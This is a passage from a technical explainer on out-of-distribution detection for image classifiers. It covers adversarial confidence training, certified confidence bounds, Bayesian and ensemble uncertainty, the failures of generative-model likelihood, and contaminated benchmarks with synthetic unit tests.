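| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

CEDA lowered the network's confidence on noise to the lowest possible value, but a search starting from the same noise still found images that the network labeled with nearly full confidence. Only ACET withstood the search. Neither method raised the test error, which was 8.87% for both ordinary training and CEDA and 8.44% for ACET.

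The last two rows show that training against noise helped less with other photographs. House numbers became much easier to detect, but confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at about 76%. The AUROC for detecting them was 85.6% with ordinary training, 85.0% with CEDA and 85.2% with ACET. A network can learn to recognise noise by its lack of edges and objects, but that doesn't help it detect CIFAR-100 photographs, which have both.

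The ReLU theorem also still applies to networks trained with ACET, since ACET changes the weights and not the type of network. Hein and colleagues could still reach 99.9% confidence by scaling up uniform noise, although the median factor needed for CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 to 45.3. Clipping these images to the valid pixel range left only 3.4% of them with more than 95% confidence, down from 99.9%. For the network trained on house numbers, half of the clipped images still exceeded 95%. For CIFAR-100, the median factor stayed at 9.9, but none of the clipped images exceeded 95%.

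### Guaranteeing low confidence near an image

ACET's search can miss images that wrongly get high confidence, so finding none does not prove that none exist. Certified methods calculate an upper limit on confidence that holds for every image within a set distance of a given one.

Interval bound propagation is one way to get such a limit. It starts with a range for every pixel, such as 0.49 to 0.51, and works out the lowest and highest value each unit could take, layer by layer. In the cat-and-dog network, suppose small changes to the aeroplane image can move the first feature anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0 and 0.2. The gap between the cat and dog logits is three times the first feature minus three times the second, so it can be at most 3.6. No image in the range can get more than 97.3% for "cat". The calculation assumes that all the features can reach their worst values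 at once, which may be impossible, so the true maximum may be lower.

A limit of 97.3% is valid but useless. The method known as GOOD therefore trains the network to lower the limit itself on a large set of outlier photographs. Demanding this for every outlier makes training hard, because some closely resemble the known classes, so a milder version demands it only for the easiest 80% in each batch. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, the averages were:

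| Training | Confidence on CIFAR-10 | Confidence on CIFAR-100 | Guaranteed limit near CIFAR-100 images | Guaranteed limit near uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 79.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Outlier exposure | 85.1% | 31.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GOOD, easiest 80% | 64.1% | 23.1% | 64.4% | 12.3% |
| GOOD, all outliers | 49.6% | 34.7% | 46.0% | 12.0% |

GOOD guarantees an upper limit on the network's confidence, which is useful only if the limit is below 100%. The guarantees are strong for noise and weaker for photographs, but in its strictest form GOOD also cuts confidence on familiar photographs to about half. Applying the full penalty from the start of training makes the network give every input the same probabilities, so the CIFAR-10 version introduces it gradually over hundreds of passes through the data.

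The drawback is much smaller on MNIST. The strictest version still had 98.4% confidence on digits, and it guaranteed an average upper limit of 40.8% on its confidence for pictures of clothing, even when every pixel could change by 0.3. For handwritten letters the average limit was 99.2%, which guarantees almost nothing. Some letters, such as "l" and "i", often look just like the digit 1.

Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU) uses a formula that guarantees low confidence far from the training data. It fits one probability density to the training images and another to outliers, then mixes the classifier's output with equal probabilities for all classes, weighting each by how probable the image is under the corresponding density. If an image is nine times as probable under the outlier density, a ten-class network's 99% confidence becomes (0.99 + 9 × 0.1) / 10, or 19%. Far from the training data,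 under CCU's own measure of distance, the outlier density is much larger than the training density, and confidence provably falls towards 10%. The guarantee does not cover out-of-distribution images fairly close to the training data, such as CIFAR-100 photographs for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

### A class for everything else

Adding an "unknown" class to the original labels gives the network a correct answer for the aeroplane. The outliers become the training examples for that class, and the rest of the training is unchanged.

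"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" (2014) describes an attempt to train networks to recognise fooling images. The researchers used an evolutionary search to produce patterned images that fooled a network, put them into a new class, retrained the network, and ran the search again. On MNIST, this did not help. They repeated the cycle until they had fifteen networks, and fooling images made up a quarter of the last one's training set, but the search still found unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

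"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" also describes retraining an ImageNet network with an extra class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has. The network's median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The paper suggests that retraining may have worked better here than on handwritten digits because formula-drawn patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs. A further test supports this: the retrained network put 45 of 70 new formula-drawn pictures in the fooling class, although people could recognise what they showed. The network had learned to recognise how the images were made, which helps against that kind of image but not necessarily against others.

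Li and colleagues found that results with photographs also depended on the training examples. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". The network then correctly classified bottles and cans as unknown, since these resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They point out that a self-driving car encounters different unknown objects each time, so no fixed collection is likely to represent them.

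In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, classifiers with an extra "unknown" class detected OOD inputs less well than classifiers trained to spread their probabilities evenly on outliers. The extra class also does not prevent high confidence on inputs far from the training data. In a ReLU network, the "unknown" logit is a weighted sum of the features, like every other logit, and nothing ensures that it grows fastest as an input moves away from the data in a straight line.

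Rashid and colleagues changed the formula for that logit so that it always wins far from the data. Their method, PreLoad, squares each feature hᵢ before adding them up:

unknown logit = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ² + b, with every wᵢ positive.

If all the features become ten times as large, the ordinary logits become roughly ten times as large, but the sum of squares becomes a hundred times as large. Rashid and colleagues proved that no original class can approach 100% along any ray, and that a ReLU network eventually labels almost every scaled-up input "unknown". In the cat-and-dog network, with both weights set to 0.1 and b to −5, the logits would be:

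| Input | Features | Cat | Dog | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 2) | 4 | 1 | −3.7 |
| Aeroplane | (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | −4.9 |
| Static | (30, 20) | 40 | 10 | 125 |

The squares catch the static but make the aeroplane harder to catch, because its weak features give it the lowest "unknown" logit of the three. To catch such inputs, Rashid and colleagues also train the extra class on a set of outliers. The proof covers only distant inputs, so for nearer ones PreLoad depends on the outliers it was trained with, as other methods do.

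### Disagreement between networks

Ensembles address the problem without training on outliers. The usual method, a deep ensemble, trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. The networks all have to fit the training images, but nothing forces them to agree on other inputs.

Their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, as in a photograph too blurred for anyone to label. Researchers separate the two with entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For two classes, it runs from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit for an even split. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the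 difference is the epistemic part.

Here are three inputs to an ensemble of two networks:

| "Cat", first network | "Cat", second network | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 95% | 5% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |

The averaged prediction is the same in the first two rows, but the networks disagree only in the second, which suggests an unfamiliar input. The third row shows how an ensemble can fail. If both networks learned that pointed shapes mean "cat", both will label the aeroplane a cat, and the ensemble will show no epistemic uncertainty.

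### A spread of weights

A Bayesian neural network replaces the single set of trained weights with a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, and averages the predictions over it. The posterior is narrow for weights that the data determine closely and wide for the rest. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks. A common shortcut, the Laplace approximation, centres a normal distribution on the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss.

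Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that it is enough to do this for the last layer. They considered classifiers with two classes, where a single logit decides the label. With features φ, average last-layer weights μ and covariance Σ, averaging over the weights has approximately the effect of replacing the ordinary logit μᵀφ with

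z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

The denominator is never below 1, so averaging can only lower the confidence. It cannot change the label, because z has the same sign as the ordinary logit. If the features become very large, the numerator and the denominator grow at the same rate, so z levels off where the ordinary logit would keep growing. Far along any ray, confidence therefore cannot exceed the value that corresponds to a logit of

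‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ),

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the average weight vector and λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

The theorem keeps this ceiling below 100%, but the ceiling need not be low. Take a network with one feature and an average weight of 2. A familiar input has a feature of 1.5, and a distant one has a feature of 15. The confidences are:

| Variance of the weight | Familiar input | Distant input | Ceiling |
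|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network) | 95.3% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 93.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 80.4% | 83.1% | 83.1% |

A small variance barely helps, while a large one also makes the network less confident on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose how widely the weights could vary before training by looking for a value that gave high confidence on held-out familiar images and low confidence on uniform noise. Their method therefore uses stand-in outliers, but only to tune this one number.

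They also tested networks with more than two classes, which the theorem does not cover. On uniform noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered a CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% and raised AUROC from 10.9% to 100%. On MNIST, the same method left confidence at 99.9% and AUROC at 9.6%. An approximation covering all the layers, which takes more computation, gave 55.6% confidence and 97.3% AUROC on MNIST.

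The gains were much smaller on ordinary unfamiliar images. For the CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer method raised AUROC from 95.8% to 96.4% for house numbers and from 91.9% to 92.7% for scenes. The method is fast, however, taking 1.7 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 151 for the slower approximation.

### Does more data make epistemic uncertainty useless?

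Li and colleagues object to these methods mainly because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, the posterior would narrow to a single set of weights and the uncertainty would vanish, even though the network could still be shown an aeroplane. In the formula above, more data reduce the variance, which raises the ceiling back towards 100%.

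They showed this with the last-layer method of Kristiadi and colleagues. Using features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they fitted a last layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, detection got worse and approached that of a network with a single set of weights.

The same mathematics suggests a partial reply to this objection. Training data narrow the posterior only in directions that affect the predictions on those data. If no cat or dog activates a certain feature, the weights on that feature keep their original spread however many cats and dogs are in the training set, and an input that activates the feature still produces uncertainty. The objection holds in full for an aeroplane that activates only features that cats and dogs also activate.

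A recent comparison also suggests that ensembles can still help when the training set is large. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, as part of *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. They used epistemic uncertainty to detect two far OOD sets, one of textures and one of plants and animals. Deep ensembles clearly beat a single network, and so did CreRL, which represents uncertainty as a set of probability distributions.

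Part of the advantage may come from ensembles being better classifiers. Hofman and colleagues attribute most of the ensembles' lead to this in another of their experiments, on choosing which CIFAR-10 images to label next.

Evidential networks try to get epistemic uncertainty from a single network by having it output a distribution over class probabilities. They were among the worst at detecting the far OOD sets, and they did worse than an ordinary network at declining inputs they were likely to get wrong. A single ordinary network was hard to beat on that second task, even though ensembles had clearly outperformed it on unfamiliar images.

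## Why does modelling the probability of the data not solve the problem?

Every detector described so far starts from a classifier, which learns to separate the known classes rather than to recognise what its inputs have in common. The natural alternative is to learn the probability density p(x) of the training inputs, without labels, and flag any input where it is low. Christopher Bishop proposed this for neural networks in 1994. It became practical for images only when deep generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, could also compute the density of a given image, usually called its likelihood.

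### House numbers get higher density than the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, mainly with a model called Glow. Glow uses an invertible function f to turn an image x into an equally long list of numbers, and training pushes these numbers towards a standard normal distribution. The density of the image is then

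log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p_Z is the normal density and the last term accounts for how much f stretches space around x.

The results below are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of colour values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10). Lower numbers mean higher density. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Another dataset | Flat image | Random image |
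|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) | 0.59 | 15.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) | 0.34 | 8.69 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher density than the photographs it had learned from. The gap was 1.07 bits per value, which adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image, a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰ in density. The whole range of house-number scores was shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the gap.

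Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal in two other kinds of generative model and with models trained on faces and on ImageNet. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and neither would stopping training early. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers, so the reversal does not work both ways. The reversal may also be mostly a problem with images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that it is rare in tabular data.

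House numbers have about the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. For a simplified Glow in which the stretching term is the same for every image, Nalisnick and colleagues estimated the average advantage of house numbers in log density as

(12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²) / 2σ².

The three numbers are how much CIFAR-10's variance exceeds that of the house-number images in each colour channel, the a's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the normal distribution. Nothing in the expression can be negative, so this approximation predicts the reversal whatever the weights are. It also predicts that lowering an image's contrast will raise its density, which happened when the researchers moved pixel values towards mid-grey.

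A flat image, which has no contrast, got the highest density of any input tested, and random noise got by far the lowest. A density threshold therefore rejects the noise that fools many classifiers but accepts a blank grey square.

### High density, but no samples

The CIFAR-10 model gave house numbers a high density, but it never produced anything like them when Nalisnick and colleagues drew samples from it. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions shows how this is possible. Its log density at x is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant, so the density is highest at the origin, which is a flat grey image if 0 stands for mid-grey.

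The squared distance of a standard Gaussian sample from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1, so it is close to 3,072, and the sample is about 55.4 from the origin. About 99.7% of samples lie between 53.3 and 57.5. The log density is 3,072 / 2 = 1,536 higher at the origin than at a typical sample, which makes the density about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher, but in practice nobody will ever draw an image near the origin.

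Density is probability per unit of volume, and there is hardly any volume near the origin. At half the typical distance from the origin, the density is about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher, but halving the distance shrinks the volume by a factor of 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. Samples are therefore about 10⁴²⁴ times rarer there. Nearly all samples fall in a region called the typical set, which here is a thin shell that excludes the point of highest density.

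In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed flagging inputs whose density is unusual in either direction. Their test flags x if

|−log p(x) − H| > ε,

where H is the average of −log p over the training images. For a batch of inputs, the test uses the batch's average −log p. They set ε by resampling held-out images. The test detected several of the datasets that had defeated plain density, but for the same pair of datasets the results varied drastically between generative models.

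A strange input still passes the typicality test if its density is ordinary. In the standard normal distribution, a vector whose 3,072 values are all exactly 1 passes because it lies 55.4 from the origin, about as far as a typical sample. Yet its average value is 1, while the average of a real sample is usually within about 0.02 of 0. Li and colleagues object that typicality always depends on which property one measures. The origin, for example, is typical by average value but not by distance.

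Noise can also go undetected. If static fades gradually to flat grey, its negative log-likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model goes from about 15.8 bits to 0.6. The density changes continuously, so at some contrast the value is about 3.4 bits, the same as for an average training photograph. At that contrast, neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can flag the static.

Researchers disagree about how much typicality explains. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) says it is unclear whether the fault lies in using density or in models that estimate it badly. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) attributes the failure to the models, noting that developers choose them by the density they assign to held-out images from the same source as the training data, which does not reveal errors on other kinds of images.

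*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that simple images can vary in only a few ways, so a model can give them high density while assigning almost no probability to the region around them. In addition to a threshold on density, the paper sets one on an estimate of how many directions the model's data can vary in near the input. Using both thresholds worked clearly better than using density alone, which supports the explanation.

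### Density depends on how the image is stored

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even an exact density would not be enough. Their argument rests on the rule for re-encoding data with an invertible function f, which in one dimension is

new density at f(x) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Where f spreads points apart, the density falls, and where it squeezes them together, the density rises. Suppose a pixel's brightness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A camera could store the brightness itself, its square or its square root, and each can be converted exactly into the others:

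| Stored value | Density of a dark pixel (brightness 0.1) | Density of a bright pixel (brightness 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 |
| Square | 5 | 0.56 |
| Square root | 0.63 | 1.90 |

The dark pixel is nine times as "likely" as the bright one in one format and a third as likely in another, although the scene is the same. Real image formats involve many such choices, including how a camera responds to light and how software shrinks the picture.

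Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a re-encoding that changes only one dimension can give every input any chosen density. If the re-encoding makes all densities equal, neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell inputs apart. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. Knowing that the data follow a standard normal distribution is therefore not enough to determine which inputs are anomalous.

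One of their examples uses ordinary pixel values. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, so both have a density of about 0.001. Only the dark grey, which is hard to tell from the black, has a lower density.

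One could reply that the distributions of CIFAR-10 photographs and house-number images do not overlap at all. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give house numbers a density of zero in any encoding, and the failure would be due entirely to imperfections in the models. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images would make every density positive, and they doubt that the two sources are completely separate. The dispute is partly about what counts as the true distribution of a dataset, and no experiment on a finite set of images can settle that question.

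### The missing half of a ratio

A detector needs the probability that an input came from another source, and Bayes' rule gives the odds of this as

P(OOD | x) / P(in | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | in)] × [P(OOD) / P(in)].

The last factor is the same for every input, so the best ranking depends only on the ratio of the two densities, p(x | out) / p(x | in). Re-encoding the data divides both densities by the same number, which leaves the ratio unchanged. A model of the training data estimates only the denominator, p(x | in).

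Li and colleagues illustrate this in one dimension. In-distribution inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a variance of 1. The points −2 and 2 have the same density under the training distribution, 0.054, so a density threshold accepts both or rejects both. But if the two kinds of input are equally common, an input at −2 is about 400 times as likely to be in-distribution as OOD, while an input at 2 is about seven times as likely to be OOD. Ranking inputs by the true training density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, compared with 92.1% for ranking by the ratio of the two densities.

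A worse model of the training data can be a better detector. A model wrongly centred on −10 gives lower density to larger values across almost the whole input range, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio and scores 92.1%. If the OOD inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the same model would score 7.9%, while the true density would still score 85.5%.

Li and colleagues found similar conflicts in practice. They deliberately worsened a Gaussian model of ImageNet features, the kind used to compute the Mahalanobis distance. Its likelihood on ImageNet fell steadily while its detection of other ImageNet classes improved. They also trained flow models of several sizes on photographs of faces. The models that fitted faces worst were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but beyond a certain point a better fit made detection worse.

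Using density alone amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space, since the numerator is then constant. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the optimal detector under this assumption. In pixel space, such inputs are uniform random noise, which is nothing like images of house numbers and is the one kind of input that density detects almost perfectly.

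Detecting out-of-distribution inputs is impossible without some assumption about the distribution they come from. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) cites a proof that no test of a single input can work against every other distribution, so it restricts the problem to inputs that differ in meaning from the training data.

### Repairs that guess the other distribution

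Many repairs fill in the missing numerator with a stand-in, as *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a second model on corrupted copies of the training data. They replace each value at random with a probability of usually 10% to 20%, which is meant to destroy the objects but keep the general background statistics. The score is

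log p(x) − log p_background(x).

If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels in the likelihood ratio, leaving only that of the objects. The background in Fashion-MNIST images is mostly black pixels, and the number of black pixels correlated strongly with an image's likelihood (0.85). Using the ratio raised the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits from 8.9% to 99.4%. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and house numbers as the OOD inputs, the AUROC rose from 9.5% to 93.1%.

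The gain was much smaller on DNA. Ren and colleagues trained a model on ten classes of bacteria known before 2011 and tested it on short sequences from classes discovered after 2016. Plain likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, and its AUROC was 62.6%. The likelihood ratio reached 75.5%, which was better than the 69.5% from an ensemble of 20 classifiers but still far from reliable. This is probably a more realistic test than telling clothing from digits, because new bacteria are often close relatives of known ones.

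*Resultant* (2024) shows that subtracting the background score widens the average gap between familiar and OOD inputs only if the background model gives the OOD inputs higher likelihood than the familiar ones. This is true of simple images such as digits, but not necessarily of others. Ren and colleagues also had to choose the corruption rate, and did so using other OOD data, such as greyscale copies of CIFAR-10 photographs in the house-number test. Valdenegro-Toro notes that users have to identify the background statistics of their own data before they can model them.

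Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, replace the background model with an ordinary image compressor such as PNG. They had found that likelihood follows simplicity closely: for models trained on CIFAR-10, its correlation with compressed size was stronger than −0.9. When they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, its likelihood rose step by step. Their score subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the model's cost, both in bits per dimension:

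S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

A high score means OOD. Suppose the compressor uses 4.5 bits per value for a photograph and 0.05 for a flat image. Random noise cannot be compressed, so it takes about 8. With the Glow figures from the first table, the scores are −1.0 for the photograph, 0.5 for the flat image and 7.8 for the noise, so the flat image and the noise both now score as more OOD than the photograph.

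These are the AUROCs for two generative models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction:

| OOD inputs | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| Flat images | 2.4% → 100% | 0.6% → 100% |
| Random noise | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| House numbers | 8.3% → 95.0% | 8.3% → 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% → 93.1% | 59.9% → 87.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% → 71.6% | 64.2% → 58.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% → 73.6% | 52.6% → 53.5% |

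The correction works when the OOD images are much simpler than the training images. CIFAR-100 photographs are about as complex as CIFAR-10 photographs, and PixelCNN++ stayed close to chance at telling them apart. Glow's 73.6% is probably too high, because Serrà and colleagues compared the OOD images with photographs the model had trained on. By the same measure, Glow distinguished CIFAR-10's own test photographs from its training photographs with an AUROC of 61.8%, when it should have been 50%.

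### Diffusion models and other recent scores

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, produce far better pictures than Glow. They can also be used to compute a likelihood, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that this likelihood has the same limitations as others. Most diffusion-based detectors instead add noise to an input, use the model to restore it and measure the error, assuming that the model will restore unfamiliar images badly.

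Li and colleagues found a clear exception to this assumption. They scored images by the diffusion loss of a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. This loss measures how well the model removes added noise, and it approximates the likelihood. The score detected photographs of plants and animals from another collection reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which the model often restored accurately despite never having trained on them. A model that has learned to restore edges and surfaces in general can also restore them in images outside its training data.

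Newer methods take measurements other than likelihood from diffusion models. *EigenScore* (2025) uses covariance, *GEPC* (2026) uses a consistency check based on symmetries, and *DUO* (2026) uses two readouts from the same model. These measurements can avoid the known faults of likelihood, but they don't determine which inputs the score should separate from the training data.

Another approach is to model the probability of features instead of pixels. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18 to test whether using pixels causes the problem. Features may be better coordinates than pixels, but the probability density still depends on which coordinates are chosen.

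Researchers were still working on the reversal in 2026. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes the usual repairs for reducing a whole model to one or a few numbers, and instead keeps the likelihoods from many points inside the model. But its method evaluates batches of inputs, so it does not address detecting a single strange image.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) changes the inputs to a trained flow model without changing the model itself. The method compares each image with a stored set of familiar images and distorts it more the less it resembles them. Heavier distortion makes an image more complex, which lowers its likelihood, so familiar images again score higher than unfamiliar ones. The method worked even when the flow model received only meaningless noise in place of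 the image. This suggests that most of the detection comes from the comparison with stored images, and that the flow model's likelihood mainly reflects how much distortion was applied.

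## Do detectors with good benchmark scores catch simple noise?

Detectors with good benchmark scores do not reliably catch simple noise. Some that do well on photographs of unfamiliar objects accept every plain black image, and others accept nearly all Gaussian noise. The usual benchmarks miss these failures because their test images are photographs.

A benchmark treats one dataset as familiar and several others as OOD. For large classifiers, the familiar dataset is usually ImageNet-1K. The network is trained on the ImageNet training images, and the detector must then distinguish the validation images, which the network has not seen, from images in the OOD datasets. The scores are meaningful only if the OOD images show none of the thousand ImageNet classes.

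### Test images that are not OOD

For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of eleven OOD test sets in common use. They ignored the images they could not decide about. These are some of their results:

| Test set | Contents | Images showing an ImageNet-1K class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | scenery | 59.5% |
| Species | animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-Hard | other ImageNet classes | 41.6% |
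| Textures | patterned surfaces | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | other ImageNet classes | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from similar class labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The rest is accidental, as when a picture in the "striped" class of Textures shows a zebra, which is also an ImageNet class.

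A detector should accept such images, but the benchmark counts each acceptance as an error. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, a perfect detector would accept about 54% of Species and 40% of SSB-Hard. The Vendi Novelty Score accepted 76% of SSB-Hard images, and some of those acceptances were therefore probably correct.

These errors penalise better models most. One of the test photographs shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A strong vision transformer recognised the pole and was confident enough to accept the image, which counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing, so its low confidence counted as a correct rejection. In a photograph of a fruit bat, the transformer lost credit for recognising the oranges in the background. The ResNet-50 mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey but gained credit because it was unsure.

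Contaminated test sets can also hide differences between methods. These are the FPR95s of two detectors on the same vision transformer, before and after Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images that showed ImageNet classes:

| Detector | Places, before | Places, after | Species, before | Species, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 59.5% | 39.9% | 66.2% | 40.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.3% | 32.0% | 49.5% | 16.3% |

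On the original Places images the two detectors were almost level, but on the cleaned ones the Mahalanobis distance was clearly better.

Their replacement, NINCO (short for "No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The three researchers looked at every image themselves, using a network's five most likely labels to remind them of ImageNet's thousand classes, and dropped any image they were unsure about. They also excluded Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet has an "orangutan" class, even though the scientific name given for that class refers only to the Bornean species.

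The best combination tested on NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, accepted 27.5% of the images, averaged over the classes. It accepted none of the Franciscan wallflowers, but 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels, and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it confused with sea lions. The fur seals can be recognised, since a vision transformer trained on a larger set of classes, including "fur seal", labelled 92% of them correctly.

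### Black images, stripes and static

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of artificial images that any good detector should reject. They call them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on each part of a program. Each set has 400 images in the sizes and file formats of ImageNet photographs:

| Kind | Unit tests |
|---|---|
| Static | uniform noise; Gaussian noise around mid-grey; Rademacher noise (every colour value 0 or 1); the shuffled pixels of an ImageNet photograph |
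| Flat images | black; white; a random grey; a random colour |
| Bands | three bands of random colours; three bands with each colour channel fully on or off; 4 to 20 horizontal stripes; 4 to 20 vertical stripes |
| Soft shapes | blurred noise; blurred noise with each colour channel stretched to full contrast; soft variations around one colour; blurred shuffled pixels; blobs |

A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of that test's images when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs. Black, white and grey images matter in practice because a broken or covered camera can produce them.

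These tests covered eleven detection methods on 26 networks. Three methods that use features often did well on photographs, but each failed several of these tests on at least 21 networks. They were the Mahalanobis distance, the relative Mahalanobis distance (which subtracts the distance to the average of the whole training set) and ViM. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image. Softmax confidence accepted none of these images, but it accepted 60.5% of the horizontal stripes.

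Similar tests can give opposite results. On a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger ImageNet collection with about 22,000 classes, ViM accepted only 0.5% of single-colour images when the colour was random, but 100% when it was black. Testing only random colours would have missed the failure on black images, which is the one most likely to occur with a real camera.

The results on Gaussian noise vary just as much. The table shows the share of noise images accepted on five of the 26 networks, chosen to show the range. The cosine method compares the direction of an input's features with the direction of each class's average features.

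| Network | Softmax | Energy | ReAct with energy | Mahalanobis | ViM | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pretrained | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-1K only | 0.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 19.0% | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| DeiT3 transformer, ImageNet-1K only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| BiT-m (a large ResNet), pretrained | 48.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
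| EfficientNetV2, pretrained | 0.2% | 11.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each of the six methods failed on at least one of the five networks. Capping large activations with ReAct helped on BiT-m, but on EfficientNetV2 it raised the share of noise accepted from 11.0% to 91.5%. Softmax confidence rejected nearly all the noise on four networks but accepted almost half of it on BiT-m.

A good score on photographs would not have predicted the worst of these failures. On the DeiT3 network, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than softmax confidence on NINCO, accepting 64.0% of the images rather than 67.3%. Yet it accepted 99.2% of the Gaussian noise. The combination that did best on NINCO, however, also rejected every image in all 17 unit tests.

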